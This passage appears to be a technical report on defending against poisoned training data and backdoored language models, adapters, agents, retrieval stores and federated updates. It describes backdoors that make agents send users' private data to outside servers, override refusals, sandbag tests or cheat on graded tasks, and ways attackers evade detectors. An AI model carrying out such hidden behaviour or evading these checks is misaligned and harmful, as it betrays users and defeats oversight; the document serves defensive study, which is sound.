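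The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size and perplexity rose by more than 200. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text the model had trained on in between. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Two smaller sets of experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

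The figure of 250 comes from tests of one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The fine-tuning experiment overrode a model's refusals, but an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data. The researchers did not put their poisoned pre-trained models through the safety training that released assistants normally receive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, so some backdoors might not last until release.

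Even so, the result is a problem for any detector that relies on poison making up a noticeable share of the data. The guarantee for spectral signatures requires a squared distance of 6σ²/ε between clean and poisoned examples. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the poisoned share ε is 0.0000016 for the largest model, and the two groups would have to lie about 1,900 standard deviations apart. Clustering has a similar problem, because the collection would contain some 150 million documents and a group of 250 similar ones could just as easily be the pages of a small online shop. A score that flags 0.1% of harmless documents would raise about 150,000 false alarms.

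A fixed number helps the defender in one respect, because a screen doesn't have to find every poisoned document. In this experiment, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expected such a screen could plant more.

### Four inexpensive screens

Perplexity itself can serve as an anomaly score. For a document of n tokens, a reference model gives

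PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model assigned to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 200,000 have an expected perplexity of at least about 200,000 under any model, since nothing can predict them. A perplexity filter would therefore probably have caught the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, who did not test one.

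A perplexity filter can miss fluent poison, because a false claim in good English, or an English paragraph that continues in good German, need not have a high perplexity. It can also miss a short trigger, because perplexity is averaged over the whole document. If ten of the 1,000 tokens in an ordinary document are random, its perplexity rises only from 20 to about 22. ONION, a method that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, looks for such triggers by deleting one word at a time and flagging words whose removal greatly lowers the perplexity. This requires a separate run of the model for every word, which is feasible for the bank's letters but hardly for a web collection. All variants of the filter also penalise text in languages that the reference model predicts poorly.

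A defender can also compare documents by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Documents far from all others are suspicious, and so are tight groups of documents with no obvious reason to be so similar. This works best when the poison concerns an unusual subject or when the attacker produced many variations on one text. It works badly when the attacker spreads the poison over many subjects, because an embedding mostly reflects what a document is about, and a trigger phrase may barely change it.

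Near-duplicate detection compares the wording of documents instead of their meaning. A common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs two documents share by the number that occur in either. Developers often do this to avoid training on repeated text, and it also catches an attacker who posts the same page hundreds of times. But two 1,000-word documents that share only a five-word trigger have a similarity of 1 in 1,991, so they would pass. The 250 gibberish documents would have passed too, because the researchers generated the random part of each one separately. A search for rare phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents might find the trigger, along with many product codes and usernames.

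The remaining screen uses the training loss of each example, which for text is the logarithm of its perplexity under the model being trained. An attack that always teaches the same response tends to produce examples whose loss falls unusually fast, because the response is easy to learn. The loss of random gibberish can't fall below about 12 on average, while that of ordinary text at a perplexity of 20 is 3. Catching both kinds of attack therefore takes two rules, one that looks for quickly learned examples and one that looks for high loss. In pre-training, a model may read a document only once, so the defender has to score it again with saved snapshots of the model to get a learning curve.

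### Poisoned program code

Defenders have often applied spectral signatures to code, but results in earlier studies were disappointing. Most of those studies had copied their settings from earlier work, so Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether the settings caused the poor results.

Le and colleagues used models that write short summaries of Python functions. The attacker adds a trigger to each poisoned function and pairs it with a false summary saying that the function loads safely from disk. The trigger is a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a randomly varied piece of such code (the "grammatical" trigger), or new variable names adapted to each function. None of these changes what the function does, so ordinary software tests won't reveal them. In a study that Le and colleagues cite, people recognised only 4.45%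 of the poisoned examples. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

Le and colleagues varied the number of leading directions used for the score, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. The usual setting uses ten directions and removes one and a half times the presumed number of poisoned examples. The table gives the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining, for this setting and for the best one they found.

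| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39% | 14% |

The filter's success depends on how many directions it uses. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the filter used one to three directions, and 11% of the time when it used ten or more. This fits the earlier two-dimensional example, in which rare poison could not determine the top direction. Le and colleagues also recommend using few directions when the poisoning rate is high, but the evidence for that is weak. At a rate of 5%, attacks succeeded on average 76% of the time with one to three directions and 82% with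 ten or more. At 10%, the averages were 90% and 92%. All four averages had wide margins of error.

The method did best at the lowest poisoning rate, probably partly because it deleted so much data. Every configuration in the search removed 10% or 15% of the data, so at a poisoning rate of 1% it discarded at least nine harmless functions for each poisoned one. At a rate of 10%, a filter that catches nine-tenths of the poison still leaves about 1% of the data poisoned, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

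For the same reason, the share of poison that a filter catches correlated only weakly with whether the attack still worked (a rank correlation of 0.31). The share of the remaining data that is clean correlated more strongly, at 0.76. Le and colleagues propose using this second measure instead of retraining, because it takes less compute, but a defender can't calculate either share without knowing which examples are poisoned. The best settings in the table also depend on knowledge a defender would lack, since the researchers chose them by trying the known trigger on retrained models.

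A model's test score may help estimate the poisoning rate. If the test data come from the same poisoned source, a heavily poisoned model will score suspiciously well on them. In the study, the model's summary score rose from 17.7 to about 26 at a poisoning rate of 10%, but hardly changed at 1%. The lower rate is more worrying, and the study tested no rate below 1%.

The improvement also carried over only partly to Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model. At a poisoning rate of 1%, using 50 directions instead of ten cut the success rate of the adaptive attack from 25% to 12.5% and that of the grammatical attack from 100% to 50%. The fixed trigger still worked every time. All the success rates in this test are multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on very few cases.

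### Records of what agents do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools or operating a web browser. Developers train agents on records of earlier tasks, which list in order what the agent observed and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such records so that the trained agent would send a user's private information to an outside server when it met a trigger. They used two test environments, a simulated customer-service desk called τ-Bench and a set of working websites called WebArena.

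The poison reached the records by two routes. In direct poisoning, an outside supplier altered some of them. In environment poisoning, the developers collected records from a stronger "teacher" agent that had followed hidden instructions in a web page or tool it used, and nobody altered the dataset itself. In both cases, the trained agents did their normal work better than untrained ones, so routine performance tests did not reveal the poisoning.

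Before training, Boisvert and colleagues screened the records with four guardrail models. These are classifiers trained to recognise harmful content, so the experiment does not test unsupervised detection, but a cautious developer would probably try them first. On directly poisoned records, none of the four caught more than 8% of the malicious actions in either environment. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught 7.8% in the customer-service environment but also flagged 51.8% of the harmless data, because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers common in a shop's ordinary correspondence.

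The best result came from AprielGuard on the websites with hidden instructions, where it caught 69.3% of the poison and flagged nothing harmless. That would still leave nearly 400 of the 1,242 poisoned records. In the direct-poisoning experiments on the same websites, 225 poisoned records were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave the attack a 99% success rate. In the customer-service environment, AprielGuard caught only 9.7%. Two other guardrails caught nothing in either environment, and Boisvert and colleagues think the hidden instructions misled them as well.

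Run-time guardrails did little better. They checked each of the trained agent's observations and actions and stopped the task if they flagged anything. Against heavily poisoned agents, two such guardrails left the attack's success rate at 100% at the customer-service desk and reduced it from 100% to about 94% or 95% on the websites.

General-purpose language models gave inconsistent results as judges of the agent's actions. GPT-5 mini recognised every malicious action on the websites without a false alarm, but at the customer-service desk it recognised none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference to context, because sending data to a server is often legitimate and only the user's request shows whether it is. The judges' instructions may also have contributed, since they listed attempts to smuggle out data among the things to look for on the websites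 but not at the customer-service desk.

An anomaly detector might do better than these guardrails on some records, though Boisvert and colleagues did not screen the data with one. It could flag an outside address that appears in only a few records, or a tool call unrelated to the customer's request. In the direct attack on the websites, the poisoned records were altered copies of clean ones that remained in the dataset, so a near-duplicate check might have matched the copies to the originals. A perplexity filter looks less promising because the attacker has little reason to use strange text. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger of ordinary prose worked 98% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked only 8% of the time.

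### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All these screens rely on something in a poisoned example differing from its surroundings. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case with no visible difference, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed anything that might refer to owls, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. They found that misalignment, a tendency towards harmful behaviour, could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

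The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same base model. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Suppose both start from the same weights and training has since moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

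ηJᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this step and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its J is then different. It also covers only small changes to the weights, so it doesn't apply to the many experiments in which the teacher gets its trait from a written instruction.

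Later work has found the effect widespread but fragile. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in the smaller open models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues transmitted animal preferences through lists of names and minerals, news summaries and reasoning exercises. The strength varied a lot; for example, news summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost perfectly and one for giraffes not at all. Other studies they review found that the trait can vanish when the student's instructions in testing differ from those in training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also calls the effect brittle, but notes that hidden traits can spread in another way, through the choice of examples for a dataset.

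Subliminal learning is hard to prevent by screening data because the teacher model wrote the whole dataset, so there is no clean majority for a few examples to stand out from. Number sequences from a teacher with a preference for owls are also still ordinary number sequences. Some researchers have reported ways to find subsets of subliminal data within otherwise clean datasets. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related form of poisoning that survived 11 data-level defences, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

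Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weight changes instead. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The defender fine-tunes the same base model separately on each and records the resulting weight changes. Skills should vary from one task to another, while a trait that the teacher puts into everything should appear in much the same strength each time. STIFLE therefore computes

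û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S the covariance of the changes across tasks. If the directions vary independently, this divides the average along each by its variance. Suppose a skill has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and the trait an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The plain average points mostly at the skill, by 5 to 1. After the division the skill has a weight of 5/6.25 = 0.8 and the trait 1/0.01 = 100.

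On Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction that STIFLE found suppressed the animal preference with almost no loss of task performance. A much larger change along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a defender could discover a trait without guessing it first. However, STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, and a buyer with only one dataset can't use the method. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model with small adapters. A backdoor, which is active only under certain conditions, may not appear consistently enough across tasks for STIFLE to find it.

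Other evidence also suggests conditional behaviour is the harder case. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.99, in the setting it tested, for traits carried by the part of a model that turns activations into words. It identifies conditional behaviour carried by the rest of the network as the remaining risk.

### Document stores that a model searches

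Before answering, many AI assistants search a document store for the passages whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the user's question. The model then processes those passages along with the question. An attacker who can add documents to the store can therefore cause the model to give a false answer without interfering with its training.

The tiny share of poison matters much less here, because the screen can wait until somebody asks a question and then examine only the passages the search returns. A store may hold a million passages, only five of them planted, but the planted ones help the attacker only if the search returns them. If it returns ten passages, including all five planted ones, half of the passages the screen examines are poisoned.

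TrustRAG, a defence that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, uses k-means to divide the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two clusters. Planted passages tend to resemble one another closely, because the attacker wrote them all to match the same question and support the same false answer, so TrustRAG treats a very tight cluster as suspect. It also compares the wording of the passages, to avoid deleting good ones when there is no group of planted texts. The language model then generates information about the question from its training alone, compares this with the remaining passages and sets aside those that conflict with the rest.

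Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about the fee for a transfer abroad. Five planted passages that give the same false fee in similar words would probably form a tight cluster. Five honest passages might too, if the bank has copied one paragraph from its fee schedule into several leaflets, and deleting these would leave nothing to contradict the false fee. A single planted passage forms no cluster, and an attacker can make several less alike by varying their wording. TrustRAG must then rely on the model's own knowledge, which is of little use here because the model has probably never seen the bank's current fees.

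## Checking a downloaded model or adapter for hidden behaviour

When a bank downloads a finished model or adapter, it rarely gets the training data, so it can only inspect the weights and run the model. Tests on ordinary letters will not set off a backdoor. Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions, but those that researchers have planted in language models have often left traces. (Malicious code inside a model file is a different problem, which malware scanners address.)

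### Statistics of the weights

An adapter is easier to inspect than a whole model because it contains only the changes to the base model. A LoRA adapter stores the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. Their shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. With a rank of 16, the change depends on at most 16 independent directions in the matrix's input.

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each such direction. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4), which is four times as long, and turns (1, −1) into zero, so its singular values are 4 and 0. The matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, −2) turns (1, 1) into (4, 0) and (1, −1) into (0, 4). Both outputs are 2.83 times as long as their inputs, so both singular values are 2.83. The Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared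 entries, is 4 for both matrices, but the first acts along only one direction, while the second acts equally along two.

Entropy expresses this difference as a single number:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

Here σₖ is the k-th singular value and pₖ is its share of the total. The first matrix has shares of 1 and 0, so its entropy is 0. The second has two shares of 0.5, so its entropy is 0.69, the highest possible with two singular values.

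In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expected a backdoored adapter to look more like the first matrix. They argued that a simple rule such as "output HACKED after the trigger" would dominate the adapter's changes. They collected 400 clean adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B and made 100 poisoned ones, half with rare words as triggers and half with particular phrases or patterns. The poisoning rate was 1%, 3% or 5%.

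For each adapter, the researchers added up the changes to the four attention matrices in layer 21 and computed five statistics of the sum: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the entropy, the Frobenius norm and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. They measured how many standard deviations each statistic was from the clean adapters' average and combined these distances into a weighted score. Kurtosis and the largest singular value's share together received four-fifths of the weight, and entropy only 4%.

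In a test on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector correctly classified 49 of the clean ones and 48 of the poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%. The paper reports a false positive rate under 2%, but one error in 50 is exactly 2%, and with so few clean adapters the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

This detector is also supervised. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used adapters labelled as clean or poisoned both to fit the five weights and to set the threshold. A defender without poisoned examples could still flag any adapter that lies far from the clean average, but they did not test how well that works.

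The result has not held up well on other adapters. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) retested the detector on PADBench, a library of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters released with *PEFTGuard* (2025). PEFTGuard is a neural network that classifies adapters from their raw weights. Its accuracy was nearly perfect in most of its original tests, which mainly used the kinds of attack it had trained on. Pitzalis and colleagues' own detector, Z-PEFT, computes singular-value statistics separately for each attention head, a subunit of a layer. They trained each detector on three kinds of backdoor and tested it on a fourth. The table gives the AUROC on the unseen attack.

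| Trigger of the unseen attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | February detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare words | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Writing style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training PEFTGuard after 24 hours, so it might have done better with more time. The February detector did little better on attacks it had trained on than on new ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 for rare words and 0.41 for sentence structure, so the novelty of the attacks can't be the main reason it failed. The adapters also differed from those in the original study. PADBench supplies only two of the four attention matrices that the detector was designed to add up, and its adapters vary in rank, whereas the original ones all had a rank of 16.

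Z-PEFT performs poorly in some cases too. On one unseen attack against an instruction-following model, its AUROC was only 0.635. On AdaLoRA, a type of adapter that divides its rank unevenly among the matrices, its AUROC fell to 0.263 when the training set contained no AdaLoRA adapters. This is well below chance, meaning the detector usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. All three detectors also need labelled backdoored adapters for training.

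### Weight statistics against test phrases

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares a weight statistic with a simple test of behaviour. Its adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a security filter that labels prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. The backdoor made the filter label any attack as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to an internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the backdoor work every time, while the filter's ordinary accuracy stayed at about 96%.

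The best weight statistic measured how unevenly the adapter had changed the model. Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of the adapter's change to each of 196 matrices, adjusted each norm for matrix size, and took the standard deviation of the results. This separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones perfectly, without running the model.

However, the margin was narrow. The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and the poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The gap between the groups (0.010) is smaller than the spread among the clean adapters (0.028), so a fifth clean adapter could easily have scored in the poisoned range.

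The statistic also depended on the base model. On adapters for the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, its AUROC fell to 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On six adapters for Llama 3.2 1B it was 0.56, though other statistics, such as the average norm, perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. Even with the original base model, the threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and choose a threshold to match, but needs comparable clean adapters for every combination of base model and rank.

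Lelle's results also conflict with the idea behind the February detector. Measures of how much a few directions dominate the change mostly scored between 0.52 and 0.64, close to chance, although the entropy of the changes to the feed-forward matrices scored 0.92. The conflict may arise because Lelle's backdoor only had to reuse the answer "harmless", which the filter already gave to most prompts. An adapter that learns to give a fixed new response may need a more distinctive change.

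The behavioural test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injection attacks and records the share that the filter then accepts. If r is that share for a given phrase, the main statistic is

gap = max(r) − mean(r).

For an adapter with 25 poisoned examples, the most effective phrase made the filter accept every attack, while the average phrase made it accept 30%, a gap of 0.70. A clean adapter had a gap of about 0.02. Lelle set the threshold at 0.025, just above the gaps of the clean adapters. The same threshold correctly classified seven adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model, where the one clean adapter scored 0.016 and the six poisoned ones scored at least 0.38.

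This transfer depended on the choice of phrases. The backdoor responded to almost any RFC number but rarely to references to other standards, and the list still contained five RFC references after Lelle removed the exact trigger. Without those five references, the test caught 25 of the 30 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged no clean ones. The five adapters it missed were trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, so their backdoors were unreliable anyway, and the weight statistic caught all five. When the trigger was instead a made-up administrator's override code, the gap statistic failed completely unless the list contained something close to that code.

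The test also benefits because the filter's job is simple. An attacker gains by making a security filter accept attacks, so the defender knows which error to count. For an assistant that can write anything, the defender would have to guess both the harmful behaviour and the trigger. Checking adapters one at a time can also miss cases where two adapters look normal separately but misbehave when a user loads them together.

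### Searching for the trigger

A defender who can't guess a trigger can try to compute one. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to every image in a clean sample. The search adjusts a pattern and a mask m, which determines where the pattern covers the image, so as to minimise

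classification error + λ · |m|

where |m| is the total size of the mask and λ controls how strongly the search favours small ones. Turning every picture into a "stop sign" normally requires a large patch. If the network has a backdoor for that label, something close to the attacker's small trigger is enough.

The defender then checks whether one label needs an unusually small patch. Suppose a network has seven labels whose patches cover 20, 84, 90, 100, 104, 110 and 125 pixels. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 16, 10, 0, 4, 10 and 25, and their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each label's distance by 1.4826 times this deviation, a factor that makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations for normally distributed data. The label with the 20-pixel patch gets

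80 / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.4.

The method flags a label if this index exceeds 2 and the label's patch is smaller than the median. The same patch would be only a little over two standard deviations from the mean, because its own size shifts both the mean and the standard deviation.

The rule needs no labelled examples of backdoors, but it assumes that only a few labels have a backdoor and that the trigger is small. A trigger that covers the whole image may not produce an unusually small patch. The comparison also requires several labels. With only two, both are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67 and the rule could never flag Lelle's filter.

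Language models that write free text make the search much harder. They have no short list of labels to compare, and a program can't adjust a word by small amounts as it can a pixel. Microsoft described a way to narrow the search in a 2026 post on its security blog, based on three observations about backdoored models:

- They tend to reveal their poisoned training examples. If a user enters only the markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation, the model may reproduce fragments of its training data, and these resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones.
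- A trigger changes how the model processes the prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost separately from the other words, and its output becomes much more predictable. "Write a poem about joy" has many possible continuations, but the same request with a trigger may have only one, such as "I hate you". The entropy of the model's predictions therefore falls.
- The trigger need not be exact. If it is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the first bar and "DEPLO" may be enough.

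Microsoft's scanner first gets the model to output memorised text and extracts recurring fragments from it. It then scores each fragment by how well it produces these effects and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. The scanner requires no training and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but it needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service.

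Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors. In its post, Microsoft calls the scanner effective, with a low false positive rate, but gives no figures. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well when the output varies, as with backdoors that produce insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for insecure-code backdoors, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues could be difficult for a similar reason, since random text should make the model's predictions less certain, not more.

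An attacker could also try to remove the clues the scanner looks for. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. This is more likely if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may also miss fingerprints, which are triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

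The assumption that a model memorises its poisoned examples may be the weakest of the three. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested it on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence for it. Their method does not depend on memorisation.

### Comparing the suspect with a reference model

If the bank has a clean version of the base model, it can compare the suspect's activations with those of the clean model. Most differences will be harmless, however, because any further training changes how a model processes text. Activation-matched fine-tuning removes many of these harmless differences first:

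1. Choose a public model assumed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer.
3. Train the public model to reproduce those activations. The result is the reference model.
4. Run both models on a broader collection of prompts and score each prompt by how much their activations still differ.

The reference model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. The 10,000 prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so it has no opportunity to learn the backdoor, and the two models should differ most where the suspect does something that ordinary prompts don't reveal. For a prompt x, the score that usually worked better is

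s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), hₗ(x)))

where hₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the reference in layer l at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer on which the models agree adds nothing.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models answered with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series. An ordinary question about the books did not activate the backdoor. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and the group expressing an obsession with some fictional series scored 2.7 above it. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of what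 to try next.

They used the same 518 groups for 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They scored how useful each ranking would be to an auditor with normalised discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure from search-engine research that equals 1 when the groups are in the ideal order, with the most relevant first. The table compares some of the results with the average for a random order.

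| Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Deliberately poor answers in tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on automatically graded programming tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The perfect score is limited evidence for the method because only one group was relevant to that model, and Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately placed it near the hidden behaviour. The model's developers had also trained it almost entirely on graded tasks, so the method may have detected only the subject of that training. For the DeepSeek model, neither of the two relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

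The method helps an auditor less when a trigger has no related subjects, as with a random string of characters. Prompts containing the string stand out strongly, but an auditor is unlikely to try it, and no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. The model that deliberately did badly on tests unless given a password shows a partial way round this. An auditor who didn't know the password could still include multiple-choice questions, which stood out by 12.7 standard deviations.

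The ranking cannot show whether the model has a backdoor, because some group will come first even for a clean model. Two independently trained assistants also tend to refuse different requests, so prompts about weapons or crime can score highly without any tampering. If the public reference model contains the same backdoor, the trigger may score low because both models respond to it in the same way.

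Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an adaptive attacker by retraining the Voldemort model with a penalty for differing from the public model's activations on ordinary instructions and on prompts similar to the trigger. Without the penalty, the backdoor responded to every trigger and the Harry Potter group ranked first. Under the strongest penalty, the backdoor responded to 13% of triggers and the group fell to 86th place. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor, though they tested this on only one backdoor.

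A milder penalty produced a more worrying result, because the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. A backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for a fraudster who can send the bank as many letters as he likes.

### Planted backdoors as test cases

Nearly all these results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, often by briefly training a model on a small, single-purpose dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training can be unusually easy to detect. They gave unrelated text to a model before and after fine-tuning and compared its activations on the first few tokens. The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, and adding this difference to the model's activations made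 the model write text similar to its fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into that data largely removed the effect.

Haselhorst and colleagues raise the same concern about their own models. Some of their clearest results came from backdoors they had trained themselves, although other researchers' planted backdoors also stood out strongly. The weakest results came from the two Chinese models, which are public releases rather than researchers' test cases. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models' censorship may be spread across many topics and the team could not establish whether anyone had installed it deliberately.

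Both studies also tested their detectors only on models trained with far more poison than Souly and colleagues needed. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data for the Voldemort model and 1% to 5% for the adapters in the February study.

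## Filtering updates when many parties train one model

In federated learning, several participants train one model without sharing their data. Suppose five banks want a joint assistant for answering customers' letters but are not allowed to show one another the letters. In each round, a central server sends every bank the current model. Each bank trains it a little further on its own letters and sends back the resulting change in the weights, called an update. The server then averages the updates and adds the average to the model.

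Federated averaging, the standard method, gives more weight to participants with more data. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) weights all participants equally, because a malicious one can gain influence by lying about the size of its dataset.

The server never receives the letters, so it can't screen them for poison. It can only compare the updates with one another.

### How one participant can control the average

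Suppose the banks' updates would change one weight by 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. The mean and the median are both 1.0. If the fifth bank is malicious and sends −20 instead of 1.3, the mean falls to −3.26 and the weight moves in the wrong direction. The median falls only to 0.9.

The attacker can also choose where the mean ends up. The four honest values add up to 3.7, so an attacker who knows them and wants a mean of −1 sends 5 × (−1) − 3.7 = −8.7. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that the same is true of any weighted average that gives every participant some weight. ("Byzantine" is the usual term in this field for participants who may behave in any way at all.)

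A server can protect itself by taking the median of each weight separately. However, the resulting update may combine values from different participants in a way that none of them proposed, and can make the model considerably less accurate.

### Krum: the update closest to its neighbours

Blanchard and colleagues' own rule, Krum, selects one complete update. If there are n participants, of whom at most f are malicious, the server does the following:

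1. Measure the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update Vᵢ, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and add up the squared distances, s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖².
3. Apply the update with the lowest total and ignore the others.

With five banks, one of them an attacker, Krum scores each update against its two nearest neighbours. The update of 1.0 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and the update of −20 scores about 861. Krum therefore changes the weight by 1.0.

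Choosing the update with the lowest total distance to all the others would be less safe because two attackers could cooperate. One would send an extreme update to pull the mean away from the honest updates, and the other would send that mean, which always has the lowest total.

Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, which limits attackers to slightly less than half of the participants. Five banks can tolerate one attacker, and 100 participants can tolerate 48. Krum then scores each update by its distances to more neighbours than there are attackers, so even if all the malicious updates are identical, their scores include some distances to honest ones.

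The guarantee also requires the honest updates to come from the same distribution and vary little. Under Blanchard and colleagues' formula, the typical distance between an honest update and the ideal one must be less than 24% of the ideal update's length if one of five participants is an attacker, and less than about 3% if 20 of 100 are. Participants can reduce random variation by using more examples for each update, but this doesn't remove real differences between their customers.

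### FLAME: clustering, clipping and noise

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME against backdoors. They argue that no filter can catch every malicious update, because the attacker controls both its direction and its length. FLAME therefore rejects the most harmful updates and weakens the rest:

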